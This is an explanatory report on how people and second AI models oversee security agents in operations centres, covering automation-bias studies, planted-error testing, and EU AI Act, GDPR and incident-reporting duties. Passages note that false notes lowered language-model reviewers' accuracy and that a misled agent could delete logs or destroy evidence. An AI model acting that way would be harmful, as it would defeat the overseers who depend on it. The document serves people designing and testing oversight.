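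One possible reason is that participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice. But the task was also very different, and people may dislike changing an answer. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. The cadets changed their answers about as often for a human adviser as for an AI, so the experiment may have measured how people treat advice in general.

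The difference between the groups isn't good evidence that AI training protects people. In practice rounds, the cadets got 77% correct, compared with 52% for the public. They also took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and several other differences, but they say they can't prove that training was the cause. The experiment also couldn't test whether people miss what a machine fails to flag.

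*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) tested people on tasks much closer to their own work. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task on the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimates shown. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of a 25% threshold that matters for DNA testing. In 38 of the 560 assisted judgements (about 7%), an expert who had been right changed to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In 29 others, an expert corrected a mistake after seeing a correct AI estimate.

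The AI helped overall by reducing the average size of the experts' errors, although it moved more answers across the threshold in the wrong direction than in the right one. The 560 judgements include many where the AI was right, so the 7% isn't the rate at which experts failed to catch its mistakes. Some of the 38 changes may also not have been caused by the AI. Experts sometimes give a different answer when they see the same image again, and Rosbach and colleagues had no group that repeated the task without AI.

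### Evidence that experts aren't always biased

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed 37 studies of people using AI to make sense of data. Many studies in the field found automation bias, where people trusted the AI over their own judgement, while others found little or no sign of it. The results conflicted even among studies where the AI made one suggestion and an expert only had to accept or reject it, which is essentially how an approval step works.

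Ziadeh and Knoche think part of the problem is that researchers describe tasks poorly and test too few of the people who would use the system. An expert who can judge the raw data needs the AI's explanation less. That could protect an analyst who knows the payroll system well, but it wouldn't help the same analyst much with an unfamiliar factory controller.

Experience on the particular task may matter more than seniority. More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. In Bono's trial, however, analysts with up to a year's experience recognised 8 to 9 percentage points more of the phishing emails than their seniors did. Bono attributes this to junior staff spending more of their day on reported phishing.

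### An analyst with a long queue

The evidence is mixed on whether tired or hurried analysts follow the AI more often. Half of the pathologists' images came with a ten-second countdown. Wrong advice led the pathologists to abandon a right answer in 19 of the 280 assisted judgements with the countdown and 19 of the 280 without it. But those errors were larger under the countdown, averaging 27.8 percentage points from the true value compared with 19.4, and the pathologists moved further towards the AI's estimates. A countdown on ten images puts much less strain on a reviewer than eight hours of alerts.

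The rarity of mistakes is probably a bigger problem than time pressure. Two of the 25 verdicts in Bono's trial were wrong, while an analyst reviewing closures might see hundreds of correct ones before one that missed an attack. According to Kahn and colleagues, a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more errors of this kind with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Reviewers could therefore catch a smaller share of a better agent's mistakes, although there would be fewer to catch.

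Because attacks are rare among the alerts an agent closes, reviewers also reopen many harmless alerts for each attack they catch. Suppose 0.2% of an agent's closures are attacks, about the rate for the simplest agent in the earlier example. If analysts behaved as they did in Bono's trial, they would catch one of the two attacks in 1,000 closures and reopen about 140 harmless alerts.

Microsoft's product closes emails without review if it classifies them as harmless. Bono argues that the trial supports this because analysts usually agree with those verdicts. That argument is reasonable for routine emails when mistakes are rare, but much weaker for systems like the payroll server, where catching half of the missed attacks could be well worth 140 wasted checks. The control group's 83% also suggests that the SOC could catch more by changing how people review closures.

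### How an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing

A wrong verdict can come with a plausible reason. An agent might recommend closing the alert because the clerk's login from another city is consistent with business travel, even though nobody has checked whether she is travelling. An analyst can judge whether the explanation makes sense more easily than whether it is true, and once it makes sense, the analyst has less reason to look at the logs. The borrowed reasons in Bono's trial didn't obviously conflict with the emails, so they could have had the same effect, although the trial didn't test the reasons separately from the verdicts.

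*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four ways of explaining an AI's recommendation. Twelve analysts and twelve graduate students with a security background each triaged 16 simulated alerts, four with each kind of explanation.

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Average time | Mental workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence level | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 37.5 |
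| Short written reason | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 42.1 |
| What would change the AI's answer | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 58.3 |
| Confidence level, with a written reason on request | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 49.6 |

Written reasons were the fastest to use, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. Explanations of what would change the answer led to better decisions but were more tiring. One such explanation was that the alert would have had a lower priority if the address weren't on a list of known threats. This is useful because the analyst can check the list.

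With only 24 participants, the differences are uncertain. Rajhans, a manager at the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, also doesn't report how people did on the alerts where the AI was wrong, so the study doesn't show how often they caught its mistakes. A style could raise overall accuracy just by persuading people to accept more of the AI's correct answers.

### What might raise the catch rate

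**Deciding first.** *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which asking people to decide before they saw the AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance. The gap between Bono's two groups is the best reason to try this in a SOC. An analyst could see the clerk's login and connection records, write down a judgement, and then see the agent's verdict. But the control group also misjudged 35% of the ordinary harmless emails. Deciding first also takes longer, so it suits the payroll server and a sample of closures better than every alert.

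Another study cited by Liu and Gao found that explanations can reduce over-reliance on AI when checking its answer is easier than doing the task alone. In a study by Banstola and colleagues, screenshots of the original records made analysts much more willing to use the AI agent. But the analysts worked in a small SOC staffed mostly by students, and nobody planted errors to test whether the screenshots helped analysts catch them.

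Sending analysts fewer requests clearly saves time. Bono attributes 83% of the agent's productivity gain to the queue, mainly because analysts no longer had to look at the emails the agent had cleared. It is less clear that people use the extra time to catch more mistakes. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group, but they were no better at recognising false alarms. A SOC should still remove requests that aren't worth a person's time, such as one to isolate an ordinary laptop for half an hour, but it shouldn't assume that people will review the rest better.

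If two reviewers each catch 46% of false alarms and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 71%. But if either can block an action and each wrongly rejects 12% of correct proposals, together they reject 23%. Their mistakes probably won't be independent, since both may find the same explanation convincing. The second reviewer should at least decide without seeing what the first one chose.

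A second AI is cheaper but may, like people, be too ready to accept reassurance. Liu and Gao asked language models to look for security flaws in code and gave them notes from an analysis tool, some of which were false. When a note wrongly listed a safety check as present, the share of real flaws the models found fell by up to 19 percentage points. Notes that wrongly listed a check as missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models were more likely to look for the check and find it. Telling the models to be more sceptical didn't reliably help.

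Checking each note separately against the code worked better, recovering 12 percentage points of accuracy for one model, though the gain for a second model was smaller and not statistically significant. The same method might work for alerts. The SOC could ask a second AI whether any record confirms that the clerk is travelling, instead of asking whether the agent's report on her looks right.

A SOC can directly measure how often analysts catch errors by planting wrong proposals in the queue and counting how many they reject. Occasional planted errors may also keep analysts alert, if Lyell and Coiera's finding applies. But these errors could make analysts too suspicious, as Malamas and Koutras's results suggest, so the SOC should also track how many correct proposals analysts reject. None of these studies tested planted cases as a remedy in a working SOC.

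The test cases must look like the agent's real mistakes, and the software must block the action if someone approves it. They should include false all-clears as well as unnecessary containments, because Bono's analysts were biased mainly by the all-clears. A SOC also needs many cases. If its analysts catch 12 out of 20, the true catch rate could be from about 39% to 78%. If they catch 60 out of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 69%. At two cases a week, 100 would take nearly a year, so a small SOC may learn more from a dedicated exercise, although analysts who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully than usual.

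## Which security AI the EU AI Act treats as high-risk

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk AI systems, and it applies regardless of how well an organisation's reviewers perform. If an agent isn't high-risk, Article 14 doesn't prevent it from locking accounts or isolating servers without approval, although data protection law and other rules may still restrict it. A security team therefore first needs to know whether its system is high-risk.

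Under Article 6, an AI system can be high-risk in two ways. The first covers AI in products such as medical devices and lifts, when EU safety law requires an outside body to check the product. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas, including critical infrastructure and employment. A use that isn't on the Annex III list doesn't qualify the second way, however dangerous it may be. Cybersecurity isn't one of the eight areas, but a security tool can still be high-risk if its use is listed under one of them.

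The most detailed guide to these rules is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The consultation on it closed in July, and the Commission had not adopted a final version by 20 November, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that there is no formal timetable for adoption. Even the final guidelines won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

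### The system's purpose comes first

A system's class depends on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. If a vendor advertises an agent for both finding intruders and ranking staff by risk, both uses are part of its intended purpose. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service doesn't keep the system out of the high-risk class if the marketing promotes them.

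Adding an approval step doesn't change a system's class either. The European Commission reasons that human involvement can't change what a system is for, and that a system can't avoid being high-risk by having the oversight that high-risk systems must have. If a use is on the list, software that only recommends locking an employee's account is in the same class as software that locks it.

The draft treats linked components as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together, and it mentions agentic AI specifically. A provider therefore can't avoid the rules by dividing the work among several agents. Separating the agent that reads evidence from the program that acts is a good defence against prompt injection, but it doesn't take the system out of the high-risk class.

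### The exceptions in Article 6(3)

A system with a listed use can still avoid being classed as high-risk if it meets one of four conditions. The security examples in the table show how the draft might apply, assuming the system would otherwise be high-risk.

| Condition | Example in the draft | Possible security example |
|---|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Converting a water plant's logs to a common format |
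| It improves work a person has finished | Making a completed promotion report clearer | Correcting the wording of an analyst's finished report |
| It finds departures from past decisions, and a person properly reviews any it finds | Comparing completed benefit checks with earlier ones | Comparing closed cases with similar older ones |
| It prepares for an assessment | Giving an official the relevant legal provisions | Giving an analyst the relevant security policy |

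These exceptions are narrow. A system that labels material "useful" or "less useful" does more than a procedural task, and one that makes a specific recommendation about a case does more than preparation. An agent that labels an alert malicious or ranks possible responses would therefore probably not qualify.

The exceptions never apply to a system that profiles people, that is, automatically uses personal data to evaluate things like their reliability, behaviour or movements. Profiling alone doesn't make a system high-risk, though. An agent that compares the finance clerk's login location with her usual one may be profiling her, but it is high-risk only if its purpose is also on the Annex III list.

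A provider that relies on an exception must document its reasoning before selling the system and register it in an EU database. The 2026 amendment to the Act reduced the information required for registration but kept the duty to register, according to the law firm Steptoe.

### Safety components and the cybersecurity exclusion

The critical-infrastructure entry covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. According to the European Commission, a safety component directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure and so prevents injury or physical damage. Examples include AI that monitors water pressure and AI that controls the fire alarms in a cloud data centre.

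Recital 55 says that components used solely for cybersecurity aren't safety components, probably because the critical-infrastructure entry is meant for systems whose failure could endanger life and health on a large scale. If a tool for finding stolen passwords fails, an attacker still has to do something else before anyone gets hurt. A recital is part of a law's preamble and can guide how a court reads an article but can't override it.

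The draft requires a direct link between the system and physical protection. A tool that only detects intruders doesn't have one, even though a cyberattack can cause physical harm, as the attackers in the port exercise tried to do.

The draft's examples of excluded systems include one that detects unauthorised access, one that looks for suspicious email addresses and stolen data, and an AI honeypot (a decoy for attackers) that identifies and neutralises threats in real time. So a security tool doesn't become a safety component just because it acts on its own.

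The line is much less clear in the examples for electricity:

| System | High-risk under the draft? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors the grid's communication networks for intruders and alerts security staff | No | It is solely for cybersecurity and is independent of the systems that control the grid |
| Protects the perimeter with cameras, radar and drone controls | Yes | It directly protects the infrastructure |
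| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Yes | The decisions concern critical functions |
| Detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | No | It only adds to what the operator knows |
| Warns the control centre of likely outages | No | It is one precaution among several and doesn't act by itself |

The third and fourth systems are hard to tell apart because both find anomalies that a person then considers. An attacker who falsified the grid's readings could cause such anomalies, so a security tool that looked for them might or might not count as high-risk.

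The reason for excluding the last system also seems to conflict with the rule that human involvement doesn't affect a system's class. The two may be compatible if a system that can only give warnings has no direct safety function. In that case, a provider might change an agent's class by removing its ability to act, but not by adding someone to approve its actions.

Another passage in the draft says that components designed solely to prevent damage caused by third parties aren't safety components. A security vendor could argue that this excludes its product, because attackers are third parties. But the passage can't be as broad as it sounds, since burglars are also third parties and the draft classifies perimeter protection as high-risk.

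The draft also limits the entry to operators that a member state has formally identified as critical under a separate EU directive on the resilience of critical services, which might exempt many small utilities from the rules. But this limit is the Commission's interpretation. The definition the Act borrows from the directive refers to equipment and networks necessary for an essential service, so a court could decide that operators don't need to be formally identified.

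### Monitoring the network or monitoring the staff

The employment entry includes AI used to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. This matters for insider-risk software, which looks for employees who might steal data or sabotage systems. Such software might compare each person's downloads and working hours with their past behaviour and give them a risk score.

There is a strong case that this software is high-risk. The European Commission's draft defines behaviour to include "potential adherence to workplace rules" and gives "employee risk profiling" as an example. A score that predicts who will break data-handling rules fits that description closely. The draft also treats monitoring and evaluation as alternatives, so systematic monitoring could be enough to make the software high-risk even without a score.

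The case against a high-risk classification relies on the next paragraph of the draft, which excludes AI used "purely and exclusively" for medical and safety reasons or to protect property and company assets. Customer records and trade secrets are company assets, and a vendor would say its software exists to protect them. The same paragraph excludes AI used only to meet a legal obligation, such as logging transactions under financial market rules. A vendor could also point out that the wording in the Act itself is "monitor and evaluate", not "monitor or evaluate".

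The case for treating security software as high-risk seems stronger when it scores named employees. Companies profile employees for risk mainly to protect something they own, so if that purpose excluded such software, the Commission's example would cover very little. The asset exclusion fits better when a tool scores events, such as an unusually large download of payroll records, and an analyst looks at who was responsible only during an investigation.

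The exclusion also depends on how the company uses the results. If managers consult the scores when deciding whom to promote or make redundant, the software is no longer used only to protect assets. If the software falls under the employment entry, Article 6(3) can't exempt it, because scoring a person's risk is profiling.

Some insider-risk software could be illegal altogether. The Act has banned emotion recognition in the workplace since February 2025, with limited exceptions, so a company generally couldn't use AI to look for disgruntled employees by analysing their voices on calls.

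A SOC's AI system could also be high-risk if it evaluated analysts' performance, for example by rating them on how quickly they read approval requests and how many of the agent's mistakes they caught. Ordinary software that counts how many planted errors each analyst rejects probably isn't an AI system under the Act, so it wouldn't be high-risk. The draft also excludes some AI tools that support workers and report only to them, so a system that privately told analysts about their missed errors might not be high-risk.

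### Four security systems

| System | Likely answer | How settled is it? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that triages network alerts in a bank | Not high-risk | Fairly settled |
| An agent that can shut down control equipment at a water utility | Probably high-risk if the utility is formally critical | Unsettled |
| Software that scores employees for insider risk | Probably high-risk | Unsettled |
| A general model that an organisation adapts for its own SOC | Not high-risk if used only for ordinary triage | Fairly settled for the SOC's own system, less so for the supplier's |

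The critical-infrastructure entry doesn't cover the bank's agent because banking isn't one of the listed sectors, and the employment entry doesn't cover it because finding intruders isn't an employment purpose. Giving the agent's evidence to the police later doesn't by itself bring the agent under the law-enforcement entry. In a similar example, the European Commission says that an accounting firm using AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering acts on its own behalf, not for the police.

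The agent still wouldn't be high-risk if the bank let it isolate the payroll server, so Article 14 wouldn't require anyone to approve that action. The Annex III test depends on what the system is for, so an agent can cause very expensive damage without being high-risk.

A water utility might use an agent that looks for intruders on its network and can shut down the controller that adds disinfectant to the water. The provider could argue that the agent is solely for cybersecurity because, like the honeypot in the draft, it acts only against attackers.

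But an attacker could use that controller to poison the water, and shutting the controller down would directly prevent physical harm. The draft lists triggering a safe stop in dangerous conditions as a safety function. The agent also differs from the excluded grid-monitoring tool, which is independent of the systems that control the grid.

A wrong shutdown could be dangerous too, because it might send untreated water to people's homes. The Act's original definition of a safety component includes any component whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health. Under the draft, whether the system has a protective function carries more weight, and classification should also take account of any backup that would prevent the harm. A separate valve that closed automatically when the water was untreated would therefore strengthen the provider's case.

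The agent looks more like a safety component than a pure cybersecurity tool, but the draft has no example close enough to settle the question. The law has also changed since the Commission published the draft. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* reports that a new Article 6(1a) narrows the definition of a safety component from 2 August 2028. The rules for AI in regulated products take effect on the same date, so the change may be aimed mainly at those products. The final guidelines may clarify whether the change affects utilities.

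A provider that wants more certainty could restrict the agent to the office network and give it no access to control equipment. The provider's marketing would have to describe the same limits.

An organisation that adapts a general model to triage alerts has a system with an ordinary cybersecurity purpose, but the system becomes high-risk if the organisation later uses it to score its employees. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's obligations, which go far beyond using the system properly. This applies to general-purpose systems too.

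The supplier's position is less certain. If a supplier presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's purpose. The system would then be high-risk, particularly if such uses were feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Taken literally, this could cover many general AI assistants. A supplier could reply that the Act defines a system's purpose by the use the supplier specifies, not by everything customers might foreseeably do.

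### Dates

The Annex III rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated 21 October 2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. The new dates won't move automatically if the other standards are late.

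If a high-risk system is already on the market or in use when the relevant rules start to apply, it has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, as Legal 500 explains. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

This protection may not last long for AI agents. Suppose a company starts using insider-risk software in November 2027 and the vendor replaces the language model behind it six months later. If replacing the model counts as a significant design change, the software would have to meet the high-risk rules from then on. It isn't yet clear whether a replacement would count, so before signing the contract, the company should ask the vendor who would be responsible for making the software comply.

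## What the EU AI Act's human oversight rules ask of an approval step

If the water utility's agent is high-risk, Article 14 requires its provider to design it for human oversight, and Article 26 sets duties for the utility as its deployer. Both will apply from December 2027. Neither requires a person to approve every action, so the utility might be able to let the agent shut down a controller without approval. But somebody must be able to oversee the agent effectively, and an approve button may not be enough for that.

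### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, has five paragraphs. The first requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. It doesn't set a minimum catch rate or reading time for effective oversight.

Under the second paragraph, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Financial losses aren't on that list. The water agent could endanger health by shutting down the controller wrongly or by waiting too long. An approval step may reduce the risk of a wrong shutdown but increase the risk of delay, so requiring more approval doesn't always bring the utility closer to compliance.

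The third paragraph requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, such as a limit on how many controllers the agent can shut down. It can also specify measures for the deployer, such as keeping a plant operator on shift. The provider must identify these measures before it sells the system.

The fourth paragraph lists what the people overseeing the system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples apply this list to the water agent.

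| Ability | What the overseer might need |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | To know that the agent can't see the maintenance schedule and may mistake planned work for an attack |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Figures on how often the agent is wrong, and practice with wrong proposals |
| Interpret the output correctly | The commands that made the agent suspicious, and an explanation of its confidence score |
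| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A way to reject a shutdown or restart the controller |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A way to halt the agent without leaving the plant pumping untreated water |

The requirement on automation bias is modest. A provider could meet it by making overseers aware of the bias without helping them resist it, though a regulator could then ask whether the oversight was effective. In Bono's study, analysts knew how reliable the agent's "harmless" verdicts were but still accepted many wrong ones.

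The stop control is probably the hardest part for the water agent. If the agent has already shut down the disinfectant controller, stopping the agent doesn't turn the controller back on. The utility might also need to switch to manual dosing or stop the pumps.

The fifth paragraph applies only to remote biometric identification, such as software that recognises an intruder's face on a data centre's cameras. The deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The requirement doesn't apply to software that only confirms a claimed identity, such as face recognition for unlocking a laptop.

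This paragraph is also the best evidence that Article 14 doesn't require approval for everything, because lawmakers banned action before human confirmation for only one kind of system. For other systems, the fourth paragraph lets people "disregard, override or reverse" an output, and reversing is possible only after an action has been taken.

### What the utility has to do

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use. If the instructions tell the utility to have an operator approve each shutdown, switching off that approval step would break Article 26. The utility can still decide how to organise its staff to carry out the instructions.

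The utility must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This could be difficult for a SOC. A security analyst may recognise the attack but not know how long the plant can safely run without disinfectant, while a plant operator may know that but not recognise the attack. If an outside firm covers the night shift, its analyst may have no authority to restart the controller. The utility could let the operator decide and have the analyst advise by phone. "Support" should arguably include enough time, because even a competent operator can't judge a shutdown properly with thirty other requests waiting.

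The utility must also monitor the agent. If the utility has reason to think that using the agent as instructed could endanger people's health or safety, it must stop using the agent and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. It therefore needs a way to defend the plant without the agent. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

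Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Logs from remote biometric identification systems must identify the people who confirmed each match, but for most systems the Act doesn't require logs to show who approved an action or what that person saw. The utility could therefore keep every log the Act requires and still be unable to show how an operator reached a decision.

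Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them at work. A company whose insider-risk software counts as high-risk therefore couldn't keep it secret from the staff it scores. Deployers of high-risk systems listed in Annex III must also tell people when those systems make or assist decisions about them. EU countries can give workers stronger protection, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

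In IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a consultant reports that deployers often assume compliance is the vendor's job. Article 26 requires the utility to do much of the compliance work itself, however good the product is.

### Three designs for the same shutdown

Suppose that at 02:10 an unfamiliar account changes the disinfectant dose, and the agent concludes that the controller should be shut down. The utility could handle this in three ways.

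| | Bare approve button | Request with evidence and time | Automatic shutdown with stop and undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | The operator sees "Shut down controller 3?" and can approve or reject | The operator also sees the commands, the current dose and how much treated water is in storage, and has ten minutes to decide | The agent shuts down the controller and pages the operator, who can restart it or halt the agent |
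| Can the operator interpret the output? | No | Yes | Only if the page includes the same evidence |
| Can the operator override or reverse it? | Only by rejecting it | By rejecting it; reversing it later needs another control | Yes, by restarting the controller |
| Can the operator stop the agent safely? | No | Only with an added stop control | Yes, if stopping it leaves the plant safe |
| Could it comply with Article 14? | Not by itself | Yes, with a safe stop control | Yes, if the operator can undo a mistake before it harms anyone |

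The bare button fails because it gives the operator almost no basis for a decision. Article 14 applies to the whole system, including training and instructions, so the provider could put the evidence on another screen. But the operator would need time to open that screen, which would make this design similar to the second design.

The second design is the safest choice legally, provided that ten minutes gives the operator enough time to respond without endangering the public. If an overdose could reach homes in five minutes, a ten-minute wait would defeat the purpose of the oversight. The utility also needs to decide what happens if the operator doesn't answer.

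Whether the third design can comply depends on the plant. Suppose one plant has a tank holding two hours of treated water, and an operator can restart the controller within half an hour. The operator can then reverse the mistake before any untreated water leaves. At another plant, water reaches the first homes in 10 minutes and the operator needs 20 minutes to restart the controller. The undo button is useless there unless a valve closes automatically when the controller stops.

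Someone also has to be watching. If the page goes to a phone that nobody answers at night, the third design has a stop control but nobody to use it. These duties don't apply yet, so the utility has no rulings under them to rely on.

### The Spanish supervisor's advice

Spain's AI supervisor would probably prefer the second design. In its guide to human oversight, AESIA (2025) usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk uses, even when there are many actions to approve. It doesn't particularly recommend a human on the loop, because an automatic action could affect people's fundamental rights in ways that are hard to reverse. The guide isn't legally binding, and AESIA last revised it in December 2025, before the 2026 amendment to the Act.

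AESIA's two examples are a system that proposes welfare payments and an insulin pump that proposes doses. In both, a person can check the proposal before anything happens, and AESIA notes that the welfare decision isn't urgent. Neither example has an attacker who causes more damage during the wait. AESIA's concern about irreversible harm is a good reason to require approval at the plant without a storage tank, unless waiting is even more dangerous, but a weaker reason at the plant with two hours of treated water.

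AESIA wants a way to switch the system off immediately and a plan for keeping the service running, whichever level of autonomy the deployer chooses. It also wants the system to record the action it proposed or took and the action the person finally chose.

To test for automation bias, AESIA suggests a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces wrong outputs to check whether people notice them. This is similar to planting wrong proposals in the approval queue, but AESIA would allow it only in a test environment, because a planted error in live use could cause a real error. The restriction is sensible for a water plant, but an ordinary SOC can test in live use if its software blocks the planted actions.

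### Can an approval record prove control?

An approval record may show only that somebody clicked a button. Phiri (2026), in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission discussion site, uses the example of a doctor who overrides an AI's recommendation. Phiri asks whether the hospital could show, six months later, what the doctor saw, which version of the model made the recommendation and whether the doctor could still intervene.

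In a reply, Royce Priem argues that some of these facts exist only at the moment of the decision, so the system has to capture them then. Remy Wehrung expects companies to use AI to collect much of this evidence. Mototsugu Shiraki answers that no monitoring tool can recover a person's reasons if nobody recorded them at the time. The basic objection is sound, although these are forum opinions and Phiri also promotes their own record-keeping framework.

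For the shutdown at 02:10, the utility could save the screen as the operator saw it, the model version, and the times when the operator opened and answered the request. It could also record whether the controller was still running and ask the operator for a one-line reason. These records would show that the operator had the evidence and a chance to refuse.

A recorded reason still wouldn't show that the operator read the evidence, because a busy operator could paste in the same one every night. The utility can address this by combining test results with its records, since either is much weaker alone. If its operators reject most of the wrong shutdowns in realistic exercises, and the records show that they had similar evidence and time on the night in question, the utility has a reasonable case that its oversight works.

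The researcher Johannes Walter, quoted by Andrews in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, says that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea and that there isn't much research on how to train reviewers.

### Automated decisions about employees

Most SOC agents fall outside Articles 14 and 26, but the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, can still apply to them. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent are exempt, but the people affected usually still have a right to human intervention.

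Locking the finance clerk's account for half an hour probably isn't significant enough, but suspending her without pay because software gave her a high insider-risk score almost certainly is. A week-long lock could be significant for someone who is paid by the shift and can't work without an account. The SOC should therefore consider how long an action lasts and how it affects the person, as well as how it affects the network.

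A bare approve button is a poor choice under the GDPR too, because a token approval doesn't avoid Article 22. Andrews cites Cornelia Kutterer, a research fellow in AI, as saying that the GDPR requires "meaningful" human involvement. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities say that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. By the same reasoning, a manager who suspends whoever the software scores highest may not count as the real decision-maker.

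### Incident reports

Companies may also have to report the attack. Three EU laws set reporting deadlines that matter to many SOCs. NIS2 is a directive on the security of important services, including water, energy and outsourced security monitoring. DORA covers banks and other financial firms.

| Law | What the organisation reports | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Significant incidents | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | A fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware, and a final report a month after that notification |
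| DORA | Major technology incidents at financial firms | Within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware | An intermediate report within 72 hours of the first, and a final report within a month of the latest intermediate report |
| GDPR | Breaches of personal data, unless they are unlikely to put people at risk | Within 72 hours of becoming aware, where feasible | Further details as they emerge |

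National laws under NIS2 can be stricter. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline to 96 hours, so companies should check which deadline currently applies.

None of these laws prevents an AI agent from drafting the report. The organisation is still responsible for what it sends, so blaming the agent for a wrong report would be a weak defence. DORA lets financial firms outsource their reporting, but they remain fully responsible for it. Under NIS2, an organisation's management must approve and oversee its security measures and can be liable for failures.

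Requiring approval also does little harm here, because checking a draft doesn't delay containment. If the SOC confirms at 15:00 that the thief copied the clerk's payroll database, it has until 15:00 three days later to notify the data protection authority. An hour of checking takes less than 2% of that time.

The reviewer should look especially for claims that the evidence doesn't support. An agent that finds no record of a download might write that the thief took no data, when the server may not log downloads. It would be accurate to write that the company has found no evidence of a download so far. The laws allow for this uncertainty by letting organisations send an early report and add details later. *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026), a guide from Australia's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, suggests that AI could draft incident updates and that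 responders should check them for accuracy before sending them.

DORA's four-hour limit runs from the moment the firm classifies an incident as major. If an agent classifies an incident as major at 03:00 and nobody looks until 08:00, the firm may already have missed the deadline. The firm should either leave the classification to a person or have the agent page someone as soon as an incident seems to meet the criteria. If an agent wrongly closes the alert, the firm may never become aware of the attack, but a regulator could still ask why the firm's security measures failed to detect it.

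### Official guidance on agents

The most detailed advice on agents from national cybersecurity agencies is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guide says that a system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. It also says that agents shouldn't take high-impact actions without prior approval, and that any request to delete logs should wait for a person's approval. The rule on logs is particularly useful in a SOC, because an attacker who misled the agent could otherwise have it destroy the evidence.

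The guide recommends both human approval and agreement among several agents for high-stakes actions, but only the agents' agreement for moderate-stakes ones. Relying on agreement alone may be too trusting, since the agents' checks may not be independent.

The guide also says that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out the water agent and probably many ordinary SOC agents, which read employees' emails and login records. The Australian Signals Directorate's guide to cyber defence, also from May 2026, is less restrictive. It recommends human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions" and limits autonomous actions to narrow, preapproved and reversible ones.

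Isolating the clerk's laptop fits both descriptions, because it changes the laptop's state but is narrow and easy to undo. Under the most workable reading, a person can approve this class of action in advance, with limits on which machines and how many. Isolating the payroll server would still need approval each time because of its impact. In July, after the Hugging Face intrusion, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated its advice to set clear approval points for riskier actions and to have ways to reverse an agent's actions or halt it.

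None of this guidance is binding. The joint guide describes itself as general advice, and the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency that co-wrote it, only encourages organisations to adopt the guide's measures (NSA, 2026). A regulator or court might still consider the guidance when judging whether a company took reasonable care, so a company that departs from it should write down why.

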